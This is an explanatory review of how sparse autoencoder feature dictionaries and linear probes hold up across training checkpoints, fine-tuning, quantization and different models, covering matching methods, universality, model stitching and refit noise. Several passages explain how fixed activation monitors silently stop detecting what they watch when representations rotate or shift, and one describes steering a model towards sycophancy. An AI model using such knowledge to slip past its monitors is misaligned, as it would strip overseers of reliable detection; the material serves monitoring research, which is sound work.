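# Stability of learned feature dictionaries across checkpoints and fine-tuning

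## What a feature dictionary is, and what can happen to it when the model changes

A feature dictionary is a long list of directions that researchers extract from the internal states of a neural network, usually a language model. They hope each direction stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as being in French or containing computer code. Researchers use dictionaries to describe what a model represents and to watch for unwanted behaviour. But a dictionary is learned from one version of a model, and developers keep training their models. The stability of a dictionary is the extent to which it still describes the model accurately after further training.

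### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the token's current vector and adds the result to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them out.

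A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) described the picture that later work builds on, in which every feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If a token has one feature with strength f₁ and another with strength f₂, the activation is f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the features' directions. They also pointed out that the coordinate axes of the residual stream are not special. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. So every feature's direction can change without any change in the model's behaviour.

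A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more than n features by letting their directions overlap somewhat. In the smallest example that Elhage and colleagues trained, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

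Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.31 (it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles). When only one feature is present, at strength 1, a readout along either neighbouring direction gives 0.31, even though that neighbour's feature is absent. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout and setting negative results to zero removes these false signals, but it also shrinks the true one from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to within a stated tolerance.

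### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows a trained model's feature directions in advance, so researchers estimate them from recorded activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it computes

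z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training chooses the weights W and the biases b to make the following loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z)

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and leaves none negative. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction ĥ. The second, weighted by α, penalises too much activity in z. A ReLU autoencoder zeroes the negative entries and relies on the penalty to keep z sparse. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A third common variant, JumpReLU, zeroes every entry below a learned threshold.

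Each entry of the dictionary, called a latent, has two vectors. Its row of W_enc is a detector that determines when the latent is active, and its column of W_dec, the decoder vector, is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. Dictionaries can be very large. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues fitted 16 million latents to activations from GPT-4, and 7% of those latents were "dead", meaning they did not fire once in 10 million tokens.

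The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) distinguishes a latent, which is something the autoencoder has learned, from a feature of the data. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 latents on the same model. The smaller dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The larger had three: one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that encode readable text. Someone who counted latents as features would wrongly conclude that the model had gained two features.

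### How a model changes

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. In pre-training, the longest phase, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect activations to be similar at neighbouring steps. If the gradient never exceeds size G, and activations move by at most L for each unit of change in the weights, then a training step with a learning rate below ε/(LG) moves an activation by less than ε. But this bound is for a single step. Over 100,000 steps the movements can add up to almost 100,000ε, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that activations at the first and last checkpoints are similar.

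Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on curated prompts paired with desired responses. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) describes it as the usual first stage of alignment, often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of preference training, people or another model compare answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning in general scores the model's own outputs, for example by whether a program passes its tests, and makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

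Some updates train far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, or none. A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a trained correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 trained parameters, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. The operator can keep the adapter separate or merge it into W. Quantization rounds the weights to store them in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, without further training. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantized model.

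### Linear probes and monitors

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight vector w and one number b. Given an activation x (the h of the equations above), it computes the score w·x + b and classifies x as positive if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers fit w and b to activations from labelled examples. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes to study what a network's layers do. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, stresses that this does not show that the model depends on that information for its decisions. Latents are similar to probes, since a row of W_enc is also a weight vector with a bias. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a whole SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels.

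A monitor is a probe or a latent that runs while the model is in use and flags certain inputs or behaviour. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents monitoring software, gives the example of a probe that reads layer 6 and scores messages for toxicity from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025, and the model replied. An insult scored 0.991, and the software stopped the request after a single token. These two messages make the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. On held-out comments, probes of this kind ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one only 82 to 85% of the time.

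### The possible fates of a feature

A two-dimensional example shows what further training can do. Suppose French text has the direction (1, 0) and Spanish text has the direction (0, 1). A French sentence of strength 3 then produces the activation (3, 0), and a Spanish sentence of the same strength produces (0, 3). A monitor for French has w = (1, 0) and b = 0 and flags any score above 2. The developer then trains the model further without changing the monitor.

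| Fate | What changes | New activation | Score of the old monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | Nothing | French: (3, 0) | 3, correct |
| Rotates | French moves to the direction (0.6, 0.8) | French: (1.8, 2.4) | 1.8, a miss |
| Is reallocated | The direction stays (1, 0), but Italian text, formerly at (0, 0), now activates it too | Italian: (3, 0) | 3, a false alarm |
| Splits | Latents at (0.98, 0.20) for French novels and (0.98, −0.20) for French contracts replace the single one | Novel: (2.94, 0.60); contract: (2.94, −0.60) | 2.94 on both, correct |
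| Merges | One latent at (0.71, 0.71) replaces those for French and Spanish | Either language: (2.1, 2.1) | 2.1 on both, so Spanish is a false alarm |
| Disappears | The layer no longer encodes French | French: (0, 0) | 0, a miss |
| Newly appears | German, formerly at (0, 0), takes the direction (−1, 0) | German: (−3, 0) | −3, no alarm |

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of damage that rotation can do. The first is misalignment, where the old w points the wrong way. A new w at (0.6, 0.8) brings the French score back to 3. The second is overlap. French now lies close to Spanish, so a Spanish sentence scores 2.4 on the realigned monitor. The paper measures overlap by allocated capacity. For directions of length 1, a feature's capacity is one divided by the sum of its squared cosines with every feature in the layer, including itself.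 The capacity of French has fallen from 1 to 1/(1 + 0.64) = 0.61. If Spanish had turned through the same angle, to (−0.8, 0.6), both features would have kept a capacity of 1 and the new w would have repaired all the damage.

Masip and colleagues hold that later layers cannot recover lost capacity. This seems too strong for two features in two dimensions, where the old monitor can still separate French (1.8) from Spanish (0) if its threshold is lowered to 1.2, though with a smaller margin for noise. The claim is more convincing under superposition, because when features outnumber dimensions, generally no single w cancels every overlap. In their framework, a feature can also change length without changing direction. If French shrinks from (3, 0) to (1.5, 0), the monitor at its original threshold misses it, as it would after a rotation. If the length shrinks to zero, the feature disappears.

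Rotation and reallocation are easy to confuse, but Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that neither constrains the other, even between dictionaries that reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, two latents can share the decoder vector (1, 0) while one fires only on French and the other only on Italian. A researcher who compares only decoder vectors would record this case in the table as a feature that persisted. Conversely, two latents with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can fire at equal strength on exactly the same sentences.

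Splitting has little effect on the monitor in the example, but it makes a latent's successor harder to find. Suvorikova and colleagues work out an idealised case in which the new latents share one direction and divide the old one's inputs between them. If novels account for 64% of the French latent's energy (its average squared activation) and contracts for 36%, the old latent's activation similarity to its two successors is √0.64 = 0.8 and √0.36 = 0.6. Neither successor looks like a full match, although together they cover all the old latent's inputs. As an example of absorption, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for numerical quantities that may stop firing on dates once a separate latent for dates exists. This looks like a reallocation, but it can happen without any change in the model.

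### Model, dictionary and data

The activity of a latent depends on the text, the model that turns the text into activations, and the dictionary that turns activations into latents. A comparison is informative only if it holds two of these fixed. Chopra changed only the model. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and used the same frozen dictionary to compute latents before and after fine-tuning on the same test examples. In one run, the layer 22 activations from before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.960, but the latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.557. Latents can change more than activations do because a latent may depend on a small component of the activations. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first component, but a latent that applies a ReLU to the second component drops from 1 to 0.

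A frozen dictionary can still miss features that the model learns later. In the table's last row, German sentences activate neither of the old latents, so the new feature would show up only as a larger reconstruction error. A researcher can fit a new dictionary to find it, but some differences between the old and new dictionaries may then come from the refitting itself, because fitting a dictionary twice to an unchanged model already gives two different results (refit noise).

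The data can also change unnoticed. The same dictionary can distribute its activity differently over documents on different topics, so Suvorikova and colleagues compare contexts separately. A fine-tuned model also writes different text from its predecessor, so recording activations on each model's own answers changes both the model and the data. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) similarly separates numerical rounding from changes in the probe's input. It finds that rounding was harmless to probes on a fixed prompt and that the problems came from the changed input.

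For a researcher who only wants to describe the latest model, all this is an inconvenience, since a new dictionary can replace the old one. It is a more serious problem for someone who relies on a probe as a monitor. Probes began as a diagnostic technique and have become active safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts. They add little computation because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), developers often train such monitors once and keep them fixed while the model is updated. This practice assumes that the representation the probe reads will stay the same through quantization, adapters and fine-tuning, which Duan (2026) calls an implicit contract in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* If the representation changes,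 the monitor becomes outdated without producing an error message. In the example, French text that used to score 3 now scores 1.8, and the monitor wrongly reports that there is no French.

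## How features are matched across dictionaries, and how far different models share them

Suppose a researcher fits one dictionary to the old model and another to the new one. To track the French feature, she has to decide which new latent, if any, corresponds to the old French latent. She can't match them by number because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary. She needs a measure of similarity and a rule for pairing latents based on it. The available measures compare latents' directions, activity or effects on the output, and they can give conflicting results for the same pair.

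### Comparing directions

The method that takes the least compute uses only decoder vectors. For each latent in the first dictionary, the researcher computes the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and every decoder vector in the second, and keeps the highest. Gerasimov and colleagues count two latents as a match if this cosine reaches 0.7. The method needs no text and no access to the model, but several old latents can match the same new one. If French and Spanish latents at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are merged into a single latent at (0.71, 0.71) in the new dictionary, both old latents match it with a cosine of 0.71, so the number of matches doesn't reveal the merge.

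The Hungarian algorithm prevents two latents from sharing a match by using the full table of cosines to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average. In the merged example, either French or Spanish is paired with the new latent and the other is paired with a leftover latent. That exposes the merger, but the algorithm handles splitting badly. When one latent becomes three, it pairs the old latent with one of them, and the other two look new. If the dictionaries are the same size, it also gives every latent a match, however poor, so researchers still need a threshold. EleutherAI used the algorithm to compare dictionaries fitted to the same layer of Pythia-160m, a small research model, and Paulo and Belrose found that refitting alone changes many latents. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both matching rules and got nearly the same set of matched latents (an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means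 identical). But their dictionaries were the same size and described the same unchanged model, so the result doesn't show how the rules compare after training has merged or split features.

A common summary of a whole dictionary is the mean of these best cosines, which *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) uses to measure stability, with 1 for perfect agreement. The mean doesn't show how much the cosines vary. It is 0.74 if every latent has a best cosine of 0.74, and also if half have 0.98 and half have 0.50. With a threshold of 0.7, all the latents match in the first case but only half in the second. The score can also be inflated by how the dictionaries are initialised, because two that start from the same vectors and don't move far will agree whatever the models have in common. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the reported stability of one SAE design to a shared initialisation.

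Decoder cosine also ignores the encoder, which determines when a latent fires. Brzozowski and Chung took the inner product of each latent's encoder row and decoder vector. In every modern SAE design they examined, the latents formed two groups, many with a product close to 1 and a substantial minority with a product close to 0. A latent in the second group detects one direction and writes a nearly perpendicular one, so even a perfect decoder match between two such latents is weak evidence that they fire on the same text.

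### Chained matches and chance matches

Someone can follow a feature through many checkpoints by matching each checkpoint with the next and linking the matches into a chain, but this can hide a large rotation. Suppose a decoder vector starts at (1, 0), moves to (0.8, 0.6) at the first update and to (0.28, 0.96) at the second. Each update turns it by about 37°, so the cosine between neighbours is 0.8 each time, above a matching threshold of 0.7. But the total turn is about 74°, and the cosine between the first and last vectors is 0.28. A monitor with w = (1, 0) that used to give a French sentence a score of 3 now gives it 0.84.

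When a feature's vector turns twice, with a cosine of 0.8 between consecutive checkpoints, the cosine between the first and last checkpoints depends on the direction of the second turn. If the second turn continues the first, the cosine is 0.28. If it is at right angles to the first, the cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it reverses the first, the vector returns to its original direction and the cosine is 1. The consecutive cosines are the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires comparing the last checkpoint directly with the first.

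Low cosines need a baseline, because the best of many random matches is well above zero. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions. The largest of F independent draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln F) standard deviations above the mean. So the best cosine to expect by chance is about

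√(2 ln F / d)

For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, ln F is 9.70 and the formula gives √(19.4 / 768) = 0.16, which is slightly too high. A more accurate approximation gives 0.14. The 0.28 in the chain example would therefore be well above chance in a real dictionary, although the match would be useless to the monitor.

The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and decoder vectors partly follow this pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 16,384 latents to GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The decoder vectors of the least reproducible latents had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they use) of 59 to 65% of 768. Putting 0.6 × 768 = 461 dimensions into the formula raises the chance level to 0.21. If the vectors used only 100 dimensions, it would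 be about 0.4. A better baseline comes from drawing random vectors with the same covariance as the real decoder vectors and recording their best cosines.

### Comparing activity on the same text

Cosines between decoder vectors are only meaningful if both dictionaries use the same coordinates. Separately trained models don't, and may not have the same number of dimensions. The usual alternative is to run both models on the same text and list each latent's activations, one per token. Two latents match if their lists correlate. If one latent has activations (3, 0, 2, 0) on four tokens and another has (6, 0, 4, 0), their correlation is 1 regardless of where their decoder vectors point.

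Activation correlation does not detect rotation. A feature that has rotated by 90° can still have a perfect activation match if the new encoder has rotated with it. Correlation and cosine similarity are therefore useful together when one model is a later version of the other. High correlation with low cosine similarity suggests a rotation, while high cosine similarity with low correlation suggests a reallocation.

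The result also depends on the text used for the comparison. Suvorikova and colleagues fitted five dictionaries to TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, and compared them on stories about animals and stories about families. The average activation similarity of matched latents was about 0.49 on animals and 0.47 on families, a small gap but clearly larger than the sampling error. In three larger models, with ten dictionaries each, they could not distinguish the gap from zero. Rare features are a bigger concern than topic, because correlation can't be measured for a latent that never fires in the sample.

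Latents from different models can also look similar because of the text they are compared on. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Transformer Circuits Thread), Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of a trained model and fitted a dictionary to its activations. The dictionary still contained many latents that fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Such a latent will correlate with its counterpart in almost any other model, trained or not, so a match between single-token latents is poor evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

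Correlation alone doesn't solve the problem of splitting either, so Suvorikova and colleagues treat matching as a transport problem. Each latent in the first dictionary holds mass in proportion to its energy, and each latent in the second can receive mass in proportion to its own. The penalty for moving mass between two latents is 2(1 − s), where s is their activation similarity. An algorithm finds a plan with a low total penalty, and a latent can divide its mass among several partners. In one comparison, a latent that fired on "mom", "dad" and "my" sent 98.75% of its mass to a latent with the same top tokens, but this filled only 54.76% of the recipient. Nearly all of the first latent's activity has a counterpart in the second, but much of the second's activity has none in the first. A single similarity score can't show this asymmetry. However, the plan depends on the text and on a smoothing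 parameter, and a large transported share doesn't prove that two latents mean the same thing.

### Comparing effects on the output

Two latents may also count as the same if they affect the model's predictions in the same way. The direct test is ablation, which sets a latent to zero and records how the output changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares these changes across dictionaries fitted with different seeds. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses a substitution test, which replaces a latent with its match from another layer and measures the damage to reconstruction and prediction. Its matching method clearly outperformed the alternatives when a language model judged whether matched latents had similar meanings, but was only competitive on the substitution test, so latents with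 similar descriptions aren't necessarily interchangeable.

Suvorikova and colleagues derive how the three kinds of measure fit together when the later layers act as a fixed linear map J. For latents with decoder vectors d₁ and d₂,

similarity of effect = activation similarity × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂)

So two latents' activations limit how similar their effects can be. But J can change the angle between their decoder vectors. For example, if the later layers add the two coordinates, the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce an output of 1. Two latents with these vectors that always fire together with equal strength then have identical effects, although the vectors are at right angles. Real later layers are not linear, so the formula is an approximation that works best when each latent's contribution is small.

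A measure that takes less compute compares logit weights, which estimate how much a latent raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Bricken and colleagues could use it because their models had one layer, so a latent's effect passes almost straight to the output. They found that it often disagreed with activation similarity. The Arabic latents of two models had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of 0.23. Another pair of latents fired on "pone", a journal abbreviation, and strongly raised the score of the full stop that follows it. Their activations correlated at 0.98, but their logit weights correlated negatively because of small effects on thousands of implausible tokens.

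To give less weight to such tokens, they multiplied each activation by the latent's logit weight for the token that came next. Correlations between these attribution scores agreed well with activation similarity, partly because the activation is a factor in both. All effect measures can miss directions that matter for monitoring, because a monitor can read a direction that the later layers ignore. Ablating that direction would leave the model's output unchanged.

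### Do separately trained models learn the same features?

Universality is the hypothesis that different models learn the same features. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested a minimal version of it on two one-layer transformers trained with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. They fitted a dictionary of 4,096 latents to each model, then matched every latent in one dictionary to the latent in the other with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the models' individual neurons in the same way, so the latents were more similar across the two models than the neurons were. The neurons are an imperfect baseline, however, because each neuron had only 512 possible matches, while each latent had 4,096.

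Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared larger models of different sizes. They paired latents by activation correlation, then dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with none of their top five tokens in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs survived. They then used two measures to test whether the decoder vectors of the surviving latents were arranged the same way in both models. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds linear combinations of coordinates in each space that correlate across the pairs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between latents within each model and correlates the two lists.

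For the middle layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. Unlike RSA, SVCCA allows a space to be stretched in some directions and shrunk in others to find agreement. The two models therefore seem to share an arrangement of features up to a flexible linear map, but much less of the actual geometry.

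The random baseline shows that the pairing matters, but the surviving pairs may not represent the whole dictionary, because the filter on top tokens favours latents that obviously agree. Even for two closely related models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, the filters kept only 7% of the pairs, and the SVCCA score at a late layer was 0.3. Lan and colleagues also found sets of pairs with a mean activation correlation of 0.6 but an SVCCA score of 0.03, so latents can match well individually without sharing a common arrangement.

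### Stitching models together

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a more practical test. They ran the early layers of one model, converted the activations with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), and used the later layers of another model to finish the prediction. They trained one map in each direction to minimise squared error, with a penalty for failing to recover the original activation after mapping it to the other model and back. The models in each pair came from the same family and shared a tokenizer and training data. The table gives the next-token loss on web text (lower is better).

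| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Early layers from smaller, later from larger | Early layers from larger, later from smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

One GPT-2 hybrid predicts about as well as GPT-2 small alone, but the other five hybrids do noticeably worse than either of the models they combine. Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models, which is fair only for the first hybrid. The linear maps evidently preserve a lot, but they lose something that the later layers use.

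Affine maps can also transfer a whole dictionary from a smaller model to a larger one. Mapping the larger model's activations down, applying the smaller model's SAE and mapping the result back up is equivalent to applying a single SAE to the larger model, with the downward map folded into its encoder and the upward map into its decoder. For the transfer from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the reported fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.21 to 0.42. This is better than random but clearly worse than a dictionary fitted to the larger model, partly because the transferred dictionary can only read and write as many dimensions as the smaller model has. It was more useful as a starting point for further training, which on the Pythia pair reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

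Single directions sometimes transferred better than dictionaries. Across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M and applied to mapped activations from Pythia 160M was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Another test transferred steering vectors, which are directions added to activations to change a model's behaviour. These were meant to make Gemma answer in another language, on 163 prompts that didn't ask for one. The average effect was substantial, but it came from languages where the transferred vector worked nearly as well as the target model's own vector. In other languages, it had almost no effect. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages.

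The same unevenness appeared among GPT-2's latents. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences so that the grammar stayed and the topic changed. They called a latent structural if it fired on every version, as a latent for the last comma in a list would, and semantic otherwise. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, as measured by attribution correlation, while semantic latents mostly transferred either very well or very badly. Most properties that a safety monitor looks for are semantic, so a good average would give its operator little assurance that the particular latents it uses had transferred well.

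### Different architectures

Models from different developers have different widths and tokenizers. To compare them, researchers first split the text into pieces that both tokenizers can reproduce exactly. They can then fit a crosscoder, a single dictionary in which every latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) argue that a standard crosscoder is biased towards shared latents because it has to reconstruct both models' activations at once. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for each model and sets those latents' decoder vectors for the other model to zero.

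They first tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The new design recovered more of these exclusive concepts than two alternatives did, but it usually also mislabelled more latents as exclusive. They then fitted it to 100 million pairs of activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. One of the latents reserved for Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and suppressing it led Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Amplifying a Llama latent for American exceptionalism produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), all five runs found the Chinese latent again and four of the five found the American one. A single comparison can also flag thousands of other latents, few of which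 may matter.

The reserved latents are exclusive to one model by construction, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed an independent check. They trained a linear stitch to map each latent's decoder vector from one model to the other. They then steered each model with its version of the vector and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the results were. Reserved latents received the most extreme difference rating more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. Shared latents scored almost the same in both designs. These results support the design, but a transfer can also fail because the stitch is poor. Some language vectors failed to transfer even between two Gemma models, both of which presumably represent those languages.

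In a separate test, the authors used the shared section to transfer a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen. They found the shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were closest to the direction, then added up the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors with matching weights. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in a very similar way. This direction and two others had best cosines of only 0.26 to 0.38 with the dictionary's 131,072 latents, and the authors conclude that the dictionary did not already contain them. That seems right, but the directions were still somewhat related to the dictionary's latents, since the best cosine expected by chance for a dictionary of this size in Llama's 4,096 dimensions is only about 0.08.

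None of this measures how much two models share, because the researchers choose the size of the reserved sections in advance. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, come closer by measuring how much worse reconstruction gets when several models must use the same latents. They fitted one dictionary to four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. In half of the training steps they used all four models jointly to select the active latents, and in the other half they used one random model to select them for all four, so that the dictionary would also work with a single model. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. When latents were selected separately for each model, activations of the same latent in different models correlated 1.8 times as strongly as activations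 of the best-matched latents from separately fitted dictionaries.

The training explicitly rewards this agreement, since each model's latents must also reconstruct the other models' activations. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only that such a dictionary can be learned for these four models. The models share a list of latents with common meanings, but each model has its own encoder and decoder vectors, so no direction carries over from one model to another.

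### Why a shared space does not keep a fixed readout working

Stitching, SVCCA and shared dictionaries all allow a map between the models, which a fixed monitor doesn't have, so the monitor can fail even when these methods find a close match. Suppose an update rotates the whole activation space by 90°, so that French moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and Spanish from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). All distances stay the same, so RSA gives a perfect score, and a linear stitch recovers every activation exactly. But the old French monitor, with w = (1, 0), now gives a French sentence a score of 0 and a Spanish one a negative score, so it no longer detects French.

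Suppose the new activations are Mx, where x is the old activation and M is an invertible matrix. If w is the old weight vector, the transpose of M⁻¹ times w reproduces every old score on the new activations. Whole-space similarity guarantees only that such a vector exists. The old w keeps working if w·(Md) is close to w·d, both when d is the direction of the feature it detects and when d is the direction of any other feature that might activate it. A similarity score that ignores rotations cannot test this condition, which depends on individual directions in fixed coordinates. Whole-space scores also give little weight to rare features. When a stitch is fitted to minimise squared error, getting a feature wrong adds very little to that error if the feature appears only once in 10,000 tokens.

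In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) fitted an SAE to one of nine copies of Pythia 70M that differed only in their random seeds, then applied it to the others. The average explained variance ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11, depending on the layer. At −2.11, the squared error is more than three times the error from always predicting the mean activation. After McCann aligned the two models' activations with the single best-fitting rotation, the same SAE's explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

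McCann concludes that the models' coordinates differ by what is effectively a random rotation. He also reports that separately fitted dictionaries match across the seeds with mean best cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. These findings are hard to reconcile, because after a random rotation the best cosine for dictionaries of this size should be near chance, about 0.18. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same initial vectors and stayed close to them, which is the artefact that Brzozowski and Chung describe. A high decoder cosine also did not ensure that a dictionary worked on the other model. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a plain summary of the work, McCann recommends reporting decoder cosine alongside explained variance before and after rotation.

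Good reconstruction after rotation may show little more than that the main directions of variation line up. In a smaller model that McCann also studied, an SAE explained 94 to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Comparing the activations of individual latents is a stricter test. When McCann ran the same SAE on two Pythia seeds, the average correlation between a latent's activations in the two models was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Only 15 to 51% of latents, depending on the layer, reached a correlation of 0.5 after rotation. Monitors built on many of the remaining latents would need refitting even after the best possible rotation.

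## How much change comes from refitting the dictionary or repeating the training

Refit noise and rerun noise both cause misleading differences between dictionaries. Rerun noise is the difference between two models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. A researcher who fits one dictionary before fine-tuning and another afterwards sees both kinds of noise, mixed with the effects that fine-tuning has every time. Before she attributes a moved or missing latent to fine-tuning, she needs to know how often latents move or vanish from noise alone.

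### Fitting a dictionary twice to the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets a dictionary's initial weights, keeping the model, the text and the order of the text the same. They matched latents between dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. They found that 42% of latents were shared in dictionaries with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160m, and 30% in dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B.

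They then fitted seven more dictionaries to the Pythia layer, for a total of nine. About 35% of a dictionary's latents did not reappear in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each refit, that figure would be only about 1% (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The chance of reappearing therefore varies widely between latents, and a large minority hardly ever reappear.

Some of these latents look meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A short description of it predicted where it would fire with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the second dictionary was only about 0.10. If a latent like this is missing from a fine-tuned model's dictionary, that is little evidence that fine-tuning removed anything.

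Gerasimov and colleagues fitted 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, to one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for its decoder vector. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Roughly 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the others, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

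An average rate of 0.75 implies that about 75% of latents find a match in any one refit, so this figure can be compared with the 30% for Llama. Part of the gap comes from the matching rule, since Gerasimov and colleagues required agreement only between decoder vectors. Dictionary size probably matters too, because the Llama dictionary had eight times as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. The models also differ in size, and one study used the residual stream while the other used a feedforward layer. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so their separate contributions are unknown. One-to-one matching made almost no difference in either study, so it does not explain the gap.

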